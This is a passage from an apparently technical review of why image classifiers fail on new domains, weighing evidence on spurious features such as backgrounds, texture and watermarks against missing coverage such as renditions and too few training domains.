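Their explanation depends on how they made the tint. They emptied the red channel and split the original picture, x, between the other two. A bluish image has 0.95x in the blue channel and 0.05x in the green one, and a greenish image has the reverse. The two channels add up to x in either case, so the tint would not affect a classifier that used the sum. The difference, blue minus green, is 0.9x for a bluish image and −0.9x for a greenish one. A classifier that has learned to find cats in the difference will therefore receive a photographic negative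 when the image is greenish, and the part of its score based on the difference will favor the wrong animal.

The training images do contain a spurious feature, a weighted combination of pixel differences that agrees with the label in nearly all of them. Nobody would notice it by looking at the photographs. Someone who counted tints and labels would find no correlation and would attribute the shift to a lack of greenish images. Both descriptions are accurate. The network learned a rule that works only for bluish images, and it could do so because there were hardly any greenish ones. When Nagarajan and colleagues made 10% of the training images greenish, accuracy fell less. That change raised the number of greenish images from about 20 to about 1,800 and also raised their share, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered.

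In the other experiment, the researchers added a line to one color channel of every CIFAR-10 picture, whatever its class, and made the line brighter in the test. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points, to an average of 57.6%, and varied widely. They suggest that this happened because the channel also held a faint copy of the picture. The copy helps to predict the class, so the network gives the channel some weight, and a brighter line then changes the network's score. When they erased the copy and left only the line, changes in brightness no longer reduced accuracy. Training on a mixture of vertical and horizontal lines also made the network more robust. A brightness absent from training counts as under-coverage, but how much accuracy fell depended on which features the network had learned to use.

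The two skews probably do not explain every gap between domains. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset without any spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors, but classifiers still did worse on the new distribution. The cause could be missing kinds of image, or a correlation in some combination of pixels that has no name, like the one in the tinted photographs.

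### Simple features and easily extracted ones

Nagarajan and colleagues contrast their work with an older account, in which the core and spurious features both predict the label perfectly but the classifier relies on the spurious one because it is simpler. Researchers call this preference for simpler features simplicity bias.

Suppose the core feature is a single number that is 0 for cows and −1 or +1, equally often, for camels. The number determines the animal, but no single cutoff separates the classes. The background is simpler: it is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. In a linear classifier, the first training step moves each weight in proportion to the average of the feature multiplied by the label (+1 for cow, −1 for camel). This average is 1 for the background and 0 for the core feature, where the two kinds of camel cancel out. A neural network can learn to pick out the middle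 value by combining several units, but this generally takes more steps.

Once a classifier has learned to use the background, there may be little training signal left to push it toward the core feature. With the standard logistic loss, an image whose correct label has a score of m influences the weights in proportion to 1 / (1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when m = 0, but falls about 75-fold, to 0.0067, once the background alone gives m = 5. *Understanding Domain Generalization* lists this effect, known as gradient starvation, among the proposed reasons why ERM relies on spurious features. If the background is unrelated to the animal in the test domain, a classifier that learned only the background will do no better than chance.

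Features also differ in how easily a network can extract them from the pixels, which is sometimes called availability. A background fills much of the picture, while the shape of an ear takes up a few pixels. In a linear classifier, if two features predict the label equally well but one has values twice as large, the first training step gives that feature twice the weight. Its contribution to the score, which is the weight times the value, is then four times as large.

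The tinted photographs offer some support for this. The minority group had to be far smaller in this experiment than with a standard color correlation to cause a similar loss. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the hidden feature, because separating cats from dogs is harder than separating one color from another.

The preferences for simple and prominent features protect the classifier when the core feature is the simpler and more prominent one. The network's design also affects which features it uses. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network on stars and moons, and it used location, which is harder for a convolutional network to use. The generative classifiers of Li and colleagues change what training rewards, because they have to model the whole image and not only what separates the classes.

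### Model size and memorized exceptions

A large network can memorize images that contradict its general rule, using details unique to each image. This probably explains how Sagawa and colleagues' network classified all the rare training images in Waterbirds correctly but still did badly on new ones.

A network that fits all its training data must memorize the images that its rule misclassifies. In Colored MNIST, a network that follows color must memorize 15% of the 60,000 training images, or 9,000, while one that follows shape must memorize 25%, or 15,000. If training favors the rule that needs less memorization, it will favor color. The same argument applies when all the labels are correct but some images are hard to read. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pet photographs show the animal in its usual setting, but that the network can make out the animal in only 850. It would have to memorize 100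 photographs if it relied on the setting and 150 if it relied on the animal.

A small network that can't memorize would also choose color if it minimized average error. But if an engineer weights the Colored MNIST images whose color contradicts the label so that they count as much in total as all the others, the color rule has a weighted error of 50% and the shape rule still has 25%, so a small network should switch to shape. A large network can bring the error to zero with either rule by memorizing the exceptions, and then the weighting no longer favors shape. This is the main argument that excess capacity makes bias-fitting worse. Excess capacity isn't necessary for bias-fitting, though, because the cow classifier with the geometric skew had only two weights. A larger network may also be better at recognizing the animal in the difficult photographs, which would leave fewer of them to memorize.

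More recent work suggests that the effect of size depends heavily on how the network is trained. Barsbey (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained with larger steps relied less on spurious features, and links this to confident mistakes on the exceptions. Such mistakes could matter because of how the logistic loss weights images. At the start, 90 ordinary images have nine times the combined influence of 10 exceptions. If the network then learns to follow the background confidently, with m = 5 for the ordinary images and m = −5 for the exceptions, each exception has about 148 times the influence of an ordinary image. Together, the 10 exceptions now outweigh the 90 ordinary images by more than sixteen to one and push the network toward a rule that covers them.

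Barsbey also reports that the learning rate matters more in more expressive models. On Colored MNIST, the gap between the best and worst settings was only about 4 percentage points for a fully connected network. The results of an experiment that compares a small and a large network at a single learning rate may therefore reflect the choice of learning rate as much as the difference in size.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* tested whether methods that resist fitting wrong labels also do better under domain shift, as might be expected if memorization matters. It added label noise to synthetic and real datasets and found no clear evidence that robustness to noise generally improves performance.

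Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, instead blame the fact that a small subset of weights receives most of the updates during training. Their optimizer spreads the updates more evenly, and it beat established optimizers on five multi-domain datasets. But higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the dominant weights encoded spurious features. Two of the five datasets were PACS and Terra Incognita, where Ye and colleagues measured mostly diversity shift, so the gains may have come from handling new kinds of image better.

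### Chance patterns in small classes

A correlation can also be much stronger in a training set than in the distribution the set came from. If 70% of all photographs of speedboats show open water, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five photographs in a random set will show it. For a set of 50, the chance is about 2 in 100 million.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, argue that networks are especially likely to rely on features that do not transfer when learning rare classes, because the few pictures of a rare class often have similar surroundings. They trained one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 equally common classes, and another on a version in which some classes had far fewer pictures. For each test picture, they compared the two networks' class activation maps, which mark the regions that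 contributed most to a given label. The maps were very similar for common classes and much less similar for rare ones.

This fits the idea that a shortage of images leads to bias-fitting, but the measure is indirect. A low similarity shows that the second network relied on a different part of the image, which could be the background or an uninformative part of the object. Wan and colleagues also assume that the network trained on equal classes relies on the right parts.

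For pictures from rare classes, maps made using a wrong label matched the reference better than maps made using the correct one. The wrong label was the common class to which the network gave the highest probability. The network may therefore have learned features that locate the object without connecting them properly to the rare class. Some repairs retrain only this last connection.

### What more of the same data would change

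Suppose an engineer collects a hundred times as many images from the same sources, in the same proportions. Chance patterns would weaken fastest. With 500 speedboats, close to 70% of the speedboat pictures would show open water. But the remaining correlation is real, and more pictures would only make the estimate of it more precise.

The same is true of Colored MNIST, where color predicts the label better than shape no matter how many training images there are. More data can help if shape predicts poorly only because the network has not learned to recognize it. For example, a network might identify the animal by its shape in 80% of new photographs after training on 1,000 images and in 97% after training on 100,000, while the setting predicts the animal correctly in 90% in both cases. The added data would then make shape, the core feature, the better predictor.

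Statistical skew depends on proportions, so adding images in the same proportions does not change how strongly training initially favors the background. More images may still help indirectly, because making the same number of passes through a set a hundred times as large takes a hundred times as many steps. In the cow example, going from t = 100 to t = 10,000 cuts the relative weight of the background from 0.26 to 0.13. Training longer on the original images would reduce this skew by the same amount.

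Whether more data reduces geometric skew depends on how the required weights grow with the number of images. If they grow as a fixed power of that number, more data has no effect. For example, if they grow as the fourth root and the minority makes up 10% of the images, the ratio r is 0.1 to the power of 0.25, or 0.56, whatever the total. If the growth levels off because the minority eventually contains every kind of difficult cow, r approaches 1 and the reliance on the background disappears. Nagarajan and colleagues measured growth on samples of several thousand MNIST digits, which is weak evidence for what happens with millions of photographs.

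More data would not reduce simplicity bias if the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly, because a larger set would contain no exceptions either. If there are exceptions, a larger set would contain more of them, and learning the core feature might become easier than memorizing them one by one.

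## Misleading features found in real image datasets

In the experiments with colored digits and tinted cats, researchers planted the misleading feature, so they knew where to look for it. With ordinary photographs, they first have to suspect a feature and then test whether a classifier uses it. They usually do this by removing, adding or swapping the feature while keeping the object the same.

### Backgrounds

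Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when heat or motion triggers them. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new ones. The mix of animals was similar in both tests, but the error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones.

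The background at a camera trap hardly changes, and each location in the dataset had its own mix of species. If one clearing supplies most of the training coyotes, the clearing predicts "coyote". To reduce the role of the background, Beery and colleagues cropped every picture to a box around the animal and trained again. The error rate fell to 8.1% at locations seen in training and 19.6% at new ones, narrowing the gap from 22 percentage points to 11.

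Cropping removed half of the gap, but the background may not explain all of that reduction, because cropping also enlarges the animal in the network's input, which helps at both familiar and new locations. In relative terms the gap grew, since the error at new locations was 115% higher than at familiar ones before cropping and 140% higher after it. A new location can also bring a different viewing angle or kind of flash, and cropping doesn't remove these differences.

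Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attributed camera-trap classifiers' loss of accuracy in new regions to both changed backgrounds and species missing from the training set. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) tested large general models without training them on the camera-trap pictures. These models did about as well as the best trained classifier at both familiar and new locations. They cannot have learned which species appear at which camera site, although they may have learned broader links between animals and habitats.

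Swapping backgrounds gives cleaner evidence, because the object stays the same. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Both sets contain the same cut edges and other traces of pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from what the background suggests about the class. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 network after training on two different sets:

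| Test images | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

A mismatched background lowered the first network's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points and the second's by 6.0. Without the same-class control, the two would have looked equally dependent on backgrounds, since both were about 20 points less accurate on random backgrounds than on the unaltered pictures. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the dependence. They tested whether the larger number of images or the finer classes was responsible, and found no evidence for either.

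Two of their other results need careful interpretation. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class, but they had searched for the worst case. They also trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and it scored 17.3 points higher on such pictures than a network trained on the original images. Training on backgrounds that no longer predicted the class could have helped, but so could seeing thousands of pasted objects.

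In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied the degree of mismatch between objects and backgrounds. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted in objects from classes increasingly unlike the original one. They measured the distance between two classes by comparing the final-layer weights that ten trained classifiers use for them. Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models tested, by 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairs to the least similar. The result depends on this measure, since distances based on a hierarchy of word meanings gave a different curve. Accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature scenes.

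Bersch and colleagues also checked whether individual patches in one vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches, still indicated the pasted object. Most of the additional errors at larger distances came from pictures in which few patches did. So the background usually interfered with recognizing the object, rather than just outweighing an object the network had already recognized. This is consistent with fitting biased data, but missing data could also explain it, since the training set probably lacks pictures of televisions in rainforests.

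### Texture

A texture is a surface pattern, such as fur or elephant skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. The networks may have needed texture, but the researchers pointed out that the networks had also never seen such drawings, which is under-coverage.

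Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture suggested different classes, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet only 22.1%. Part of the reason is that small local details are often enough to identify the class of an ImageNet picture. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the test pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training images in the styles of random paintings, texture no longer predicted the class, and a ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81% of the time.

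Recent work disputes what the original test measured. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that it shows which cue wins a conflict, and not how much a network needs each cue in an ordinary picture. They also object that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which gave texture more area than shape. In their own test, they suppressed one property at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept:

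| What the researchers did to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled a 3 × 3 grid of tiles (global shape) | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Shuffled a 6 × 6 grid of tiles (local shape) | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Smoothed surfaces but kept edges (texture) | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Removed color | 100% | 92% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear. Networks for satellite images depend more on texture, and those for medical images depend more on color.

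But a larger drop can also mean that the researchers did more damage to the picture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the damage on a common scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

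SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(clean images)

so an SDI of 0.5 means that the classes are half as separable as before. At equal SDI, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which distorts shape.

This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but Jiang and colleagues changed more than the scale. They replaced tile shuffling, which had caused the largest drop, with warping, which left ResNet-50 with 72% of its accuracy at a typical setting. Blurring also weakens the edges that define a shape, and hand-designed measurements may not detect the same damage that affects a network.

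In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found problems with the original cue-conflict pictures. When CNNs could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. People often disagreed about which texture they were seeing. Kim and colleagues built a new test with clearer pictures from 20 classes, half of them easy to recognize by shape and half by texture. They scored a network by how high it ranked the correct class. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's total score, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. Because they chose the classes to balance the two cues, 0.49 may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

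The old 78% figure depends heavily on how the test works, and researchers have not settled how much CNNs rely on texture. For domain shift, it also matters whether texture stops predicting the label. Fur is a useful cue for the label as long as every test picture is a photograph, but it fails in a line drawing.

The suppression tests can't fully separate the two explanations either, because a shuffled photograph is itself a new kind of image. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial block edges and that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways. ResNet-50's improvement from 28% to 62% may therefore come partly from training on similarly altered images. The tests also don't show whether networks that rely less on texture generalize better.

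### Marks left by the way people collected the images

Many of the training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that the watermark contains the name of a carton factory or its contact person. They suspect that cartons and such watermarks really do tend to appear together in pictures on the web. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has the watermark. ResNet-50 classifies 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

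That comparison alone is weak evidence, since cartons might be hard to recognize. Li and colleagues therefore added a similar watermark to every validation picture, and accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. A watermark across the middle of a picture partly covers the object and should make it harder to recognize, so this increase is strong evidence that the network used the watermark.

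Over all 1,000 classes, the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so the mark must also have reduced accuracy in ways other than making objects look like cartons, perhaps by hiding part of the object or because marked pictures of most classes were rare in the training data.

Larger models and larger training sets reduced the effect but did not remove it. Li and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions on the web. The watermark lowered their overall accuracy by about 4 or 5 points but still raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. At least one of the web collections used to train CLIP also contains cartons with watermarks, so a larger collection can include the same misleading pattern.

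Reducing a classifier's dependence on one misleading feature can increase its dependence on another. When the watermark was added to images, a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images to reduce its reliance on texture gained 52 points of accuracy on cartons, compared with 40 for a ResNet-50 without that training. The evidence is mixed, though, because the watermark lowered accuracy across all classes by 17.3 points for the first network and 26.7 for the second.

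Other traces of collection are invisible to people, such as the traces of resolution that may explain why networks do so well at "Name That Dataset". But those networks trained on the task of naming the source, and a network trained to recognize animals might not pick up the same traces. The carton experiment supplies this missing step for the watermark, because an ordinary classifier learned to use it. (Tags that identify a hospital can play the same role in medical images.)

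Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for signals that make no sense to people. In each CIFAR-10 picture, they kept the 5% of pixels that best supported a trained network's answer and blanked out the rest. New networks trained on these masked pictures lost little accuracy on test pictures masked the same way. The result was similar on ImageNet with 10% of the pixels, many of them near the image edges. As in the stars and moons example, a test set from the same source can't expose such a signal.

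The first network's answer determined which pixels remained, so their positions may reveal that answer. One network classified images reduced to its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another network of the same design classified only 25.8% of those images correctly. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the data contain many different patterns that a network could learn. The gap in accuracy also means that one network's selected pixels are poor evidence of what another network uses.

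### Finding misleading features automatically

Testing one suspected feature at a time is slow, and people may never suspect some of them. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a partly automatic method. They split a network's score for a class into separate contributions:

score for class k = α₁ + α₂ + … + constant

Each α measures one way the training pictures of that class differ from one another. For hummingbirds, one α is high when the picture contains a red bird feeder. For each α, the program generates an artificial image that makes it as large as possible, then selects the ten images per class that the network most confidently assigns to that class. A person looks at each selected image, along with the training pictures that have the highest values of the same α, and marks the image if it mainly shows something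 other than the object.

The search took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. One person marked 337 features, and a second person checked them and removed 15, leaving 322 in 230 classes. The second person looked only at the marked features, so the check could not find any that the first person had missed. An earlier search with looser criteria found 630 features in 357 classes but missed the bird feeder. Neither count is a reliable estimate of how many misleading features ImageNet contains.

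Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their findings with real photographs. For 100 of the features, they collected 75 pictures each that show the feature without the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird or graffiti with no freight car. A classifier's score on this test set, called Spurious ImageNet, is the probability that it rates a picture of the object higher for the object's class than a picture with only the feature. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

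ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.80 when trained only on standard ImageNet and 0.91 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes. Some of the misleading objects, including bird feeders, have their own class there. This suggests that supplying the missing kind of picture can weaken a misleading association, although the larger collection also added millions of other pictures.

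The scores are a poor measure of how often a classifier makes such mistakes in practice, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a picture only if at least two of four existing classifiers had gotten it wrong. Many of the pictures also have no correct answer among the 1,000 classes, so "hummingbird" may just be the best available guess for a feeder. But in several pictures a bee sits on the feeder, and the classifiers still answered "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the classes.

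More recent tools try to locate misleading features without a person looking through each class. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare three networks:

- the network under examination, for example one that classifies birds;
- a network that learned to predict the suspected feature, such as a water or land background;
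- a reference network that learned the original task from data in which the suspected feature is roughly balanced.

For each network, the tool divides the picture into a grid and ranks the squares by how much they contributed to the answer. It then removes from the bird and background networks' rankings whatever the reference network's ranking can explain, and calculates the correlation between what is left. A high correlation means that the two networks emphasize the same squares in a way that the reference network's ranking does not explain. The tool then groups pictures with similar patterns. OSCAR, a 2025 tool from some of the same researchers, averaged over the whole dataset, which can hide a feature that affects only some of the pictures.

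On five datasets, including Waterbirds and Camelyon17, error rates differed between the groups, so an examiner can use the groups to find pictures that need attention. When the researchers weakened the suspicious regions inside the network and strengthened the relevant ones, the differences in accuracy between groups generally shrank. This supports the maps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from weakening the suspicious regions.

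A more basic limit of the tool is that someone must name the suspected feature and label the images for it beforehand. The tool can show where that feature has its effect, but it would not have discovered the carton watermark. A map may also have no particular region to mark if the feature covers the whole image, like the stain color in Camelyon17. And two networks can emphasize the same square for different reasons, so overlap alone does not prove that the bird network uses the background.

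### From using a feature to failing because of it

A classifier that uses a misleading feature can fail in a new domain for another reason. The feature lowers accuracy only if its relation to the label changes in that domain and the classifier relies on the feature enough for its predictions to change.

A ResNet-50 lost 14.3 percentage points of accuracy when Xiao and colleagues gave the objects random backgrounds. Suppose the same model is 20 points less accurate on pictures from a new camera. If the objects in those pictures have their usual backgrounds, mismatched backgrounds explain none of the drop. If half of the pictures have random backgrounds, and these reduce accuracy on that half by as much as in the experiment, they explain about 7 points of the drop, and something else must account for the other 13.

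A feature can also be enough to produce a wrong answer without being necessary for the right one. A feeder alone can trigger the answer "hummingbird", but about 70% of the hummingbirds in the training set appear without one, so the network had many images from which to learn the bird itself. Neuhaus and colleagues took all such features they had found and deleted their positive contributions to ConvNeXt-L's scores. The network's result on Spurious ImageNet rose from 0.803 to 0.819, while its ordinary ImageNet accuracy stayed at 84.8%. Since the network hardly needed those contributions for its correct answers, its accuracy would probably not fall much in a new domain where the features are absent.

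Restoring the old feature in the images the classifier gets wrong provides better evidence. In the carton experiment, adding the watermark more than made up for the low accuracy on that class. Few studies of a real change of hospital or camera can restore a feature so precisely. Even the carton result does not rule out under-coverage as part of the cause, because a network trained on many more cartons without a watermark might have learned to recognize the box.

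## Failures caused by missing coverage

To test whether missing coverage causes these failures, researchers need to control which kinds of image the training set contains. CLIP is a useful test case because it classifies sketches and paintings much more accurately than earlier networks trained on ImageNet. It may have learned more robust features from a huge variety of photographs, or it may simply have trained on many sketches and paintings.

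### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They started with about 200 million captioned images from the web. One researcher labeled 19,000 of the images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine surface detail counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified surfaces, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. The team then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest of the collection.

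They set the classifiers' thresholds so that, on a labeled validation set, 98% of the images selected for each domain belonged to it. These strict thresholds left 57 million natural images, nearly all photographs, and 16 million renditions. Almost two thirds of the collection fell into neither set. The researchers also filtered the standard test sets, several of which contained images from both domains. For example, 101 of 1,000 images sampled from a test set of paintings were photographs.

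They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. These are the average accuracies on the cleaned tests:

| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million random images from the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

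Both models were trained on the same number of images, because the researchers replaced photographs with renditions rather than adding 13 million renditions to all 57 million photographs. A larger dataset therefore can't explain the second model's 23-point gain on renditions. Its accuracy on photographs fell by only 0.7 points.

Training on more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared models trained on 4 million to 57 million photographs with models trained on random image sets of the same size. At every size, the photograph-only model was about as accurate as the other model on photographs, but only about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests.

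An earlier study by some of the same researchers had seemed to suggest the opposite. They removed the training images most similar to the test images, and CLIP still did well. The new classifiers identified at least 11 million renditions that remained in that training set. CLIP therefore did not need near copies of the test images, but it may well have needed other images in the same styles.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of photographs fixed and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. Models evidently learn something from photographs that carries over to renditions. This also fits the 17.8% in the table, which is far above chance for tests with between 200 and about 1,000 classes. But a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of photographs.

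The filters selected images by style and did not balance the objects in them. Some objects may be more common among the renditions than among the photographs, so part of the gain may come from training on more images of those objects. Filtering errors would probably shrink the measured gain, because any renditions left among the photographs would help the photograph-only model on the rendition tests.

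This is strong evidence that the missing renditions caused most of the difference, but it does not show why the photograph-only model failed. The model may have lacked useful features for line drawings, or it may have relied on texture, which many drawings lack. Adding renditions would help in either case, because it would supply the missing kind of image and make texture a less reliable guide to the label. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention the second possibility and say their results suggest that more photographs alone would not fully solve that problem.

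### Images that pre-training taught poorly

Having similar images in the training data may not be enough. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied pre-trained CLIP models that receive further training on several domains before a test on a new one. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and a caption into another list, v. Its training makes the two lists similar for an image and its own caption. The researchers measured this similarity for each test image and a caption with the correct label, such as "A photo of a dog":

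alignment = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

They calculated this score before the further training. Their alignment hypothesis is that a model will do well on an image from a new domain if and only if the score is already high.

For comparison, they searched a web collection of 400 million images for the one most similar to each test image. Similarity to that image only weakly predicted accuracy after the further training. Alignment predicted it much better, with accuracy close to zero at some low scores and close to perfect at high ones.

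Teterwak and colleagues then divided the test images of five multi-domain datasets at an alignment of 0.21. They left out images below 0.15, too many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often had the name of the object written in them. The average accuracies were:

| Further training | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM on the other domains | 71.1% | 47.0% |
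| CLIPood, which keeps the model close to its pre-trained state | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| All domains, including the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The last row gives a rough idea of how hard the images are. Even with training images from the test domain, accuracy was 15.2 points lower on the poorly aligned images, so they are harder for reasons other than the domain shift. CLIPood's accuracy was 27.6 points lower on them, and difficulty less easily explains the additional gap of about 12 points. The researchers also chose the 0.21 threshold because accuracy began to rise sharply there, which probably makes the contrast look larger.

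Much of the remaining contrast comes from Terra Incognita, the camera-trap collection. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the model trained on all domains scored 83.2%. On the other four datasets, CLIPood trailed that model by an average of 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 points on poorly aligned ones. The hypothesis still holds on these four, but the effect is much smaller than in the overall averages.

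An image can also have low alignment for reasons other than under-coverage, such as a small object or surroundings that suggest something else. When an automated tool compared well-aligned and poorly aligned car pictures in one domain, it often described the poorly aligned ones as "historical architecture". CLIP may have trained on thousands of similar street scenes whose captions named the buildings but not the cars. More such pictures with similar captions might not help it recognize the cars. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about why an image is well or poorly aligned.

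### A lower bound on the number of domains

When each hospital or camera is a domain, a dataset may have enough images but too few domains. Wang and colleagues argue that this shortage is why classifiers generally fail to generalize across domains. They point out that none of the seven datasets in DomainBed, a widely used benchmark that includes PACS and Terra Incognita, has more than six domains.

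They support the claim with a theorem about a simplified world with m possible inputs and two labels. Every domain contains the same inputs, but each domain draws its own labels for them at random, usually with a preference for one label over the other. The classifier gets unlimited data from each of E training domains and has to predict labels across all domains. If E is large enough relative to the flexibility of the classifiers under consideration, then

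R ≥ c · min( (m − 1) / (E h), √((m − 1) / E) )

Here R is the excess error, or how much worse the best possible training method does than the best classifier when the domains come from the least favorable distribution. The minimum degree to which the domains favor one label is h, which lies between 0 and 1, and c is a constant.

Each domain in effect provides one label for each input, and more data from that domain only repeats it. If the preference across domains for one label is weak, the second term of the bound is the smaller one, and halving the bound takes four times as many domains. If the preference is strong, twice as many are enough.

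The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show that real hospitals or cameras require so many domains. It also does not describe under-coverage, because all the domains have the same inputs and differ only in how those inputs are labeled. Wang and colleagues leave domains with different inputs to future work.

### Why more domains helped on Colored MNIST

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on up to 192 versions of Colored MNIST, in which the digit's shape always agrees with the label 75% of the time. Each training domain had about 7,000 images and its own probability p that the color contradicted the label, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 1. In the test domain p was 0.5, so color carried no information. ERM became more accurate as the number of domains grew:

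| Training domains | Accuracy of ERM | Standard deviation of the pooled p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 0.144 |
| 10 | 72.3% | 0.091 |
| 48 | 73.9% | 0.042 |
| 192 | 74.4% | 0.021 |

The last column, which is not part of their results, suggests a different reading. ERM pools the images from all domains, so how useful color is in training depends on the average of their p values. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289, and the average of E such numbers has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.289/√E. With four domains, color often contradicts the label in about 36% or 64% of the pooled images, which makes it a useful cue. With 192 domains, the figure is usually between 48% and 52%, so color is almost useless. The classifier then has to use shape, and its accuracy approaches the 75% that shape allows.

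In this experiment, adding domains removed a misleading correlation. The number of domains was not essential, because color would have been just as useless with a single training domain at p = 0.5 or with two equally large domains at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9.

However, the color correlation probably does not explain the whole increase. An ideal classifier would recognize every digit perfectly and follow color only if color predicted the pooled labels better than shape did. With four domains, the average p is below 0.25 or above 0.75 in one case out of 12. The ideal classifier would score 50% in the test domain in those cases and 75% in all others, for an average of 72.9%, whereas ERM scored only 67.0%.

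A real network may rely on color when a digit is hard to read, or lose accuracy by memorizing wrong labels. The number of images also grew with the number of domains, from about 28,000 to 1.3 million. MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so most of the added images must have been repeated digits in new colors, but even these could discourage memorization. The researchers also tried between 1,000 and 20,000 images per domain, and accuracy generally still rose with the number of domains, but in each experiment the total number of images rose too. Keeping the total fixed, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, would separate the effect of more domains from the effect of more images.

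Wang and colleagues' other experiment is closer to a case of missing coverage. Each training domain contained digits rotated by a random angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and the test digits were rotated by 45 degrees. Adding domains brought the training angles closer to the test angle. The nearest one is on average 15 degrees away with two domains, but less than a quarter of a degree away with 192. Adding domains could not have helped by removing a correlation between angle and label, because the two were unrelated. Accuracy rose here too, although the total number of images again grew.

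### How many domains are enough

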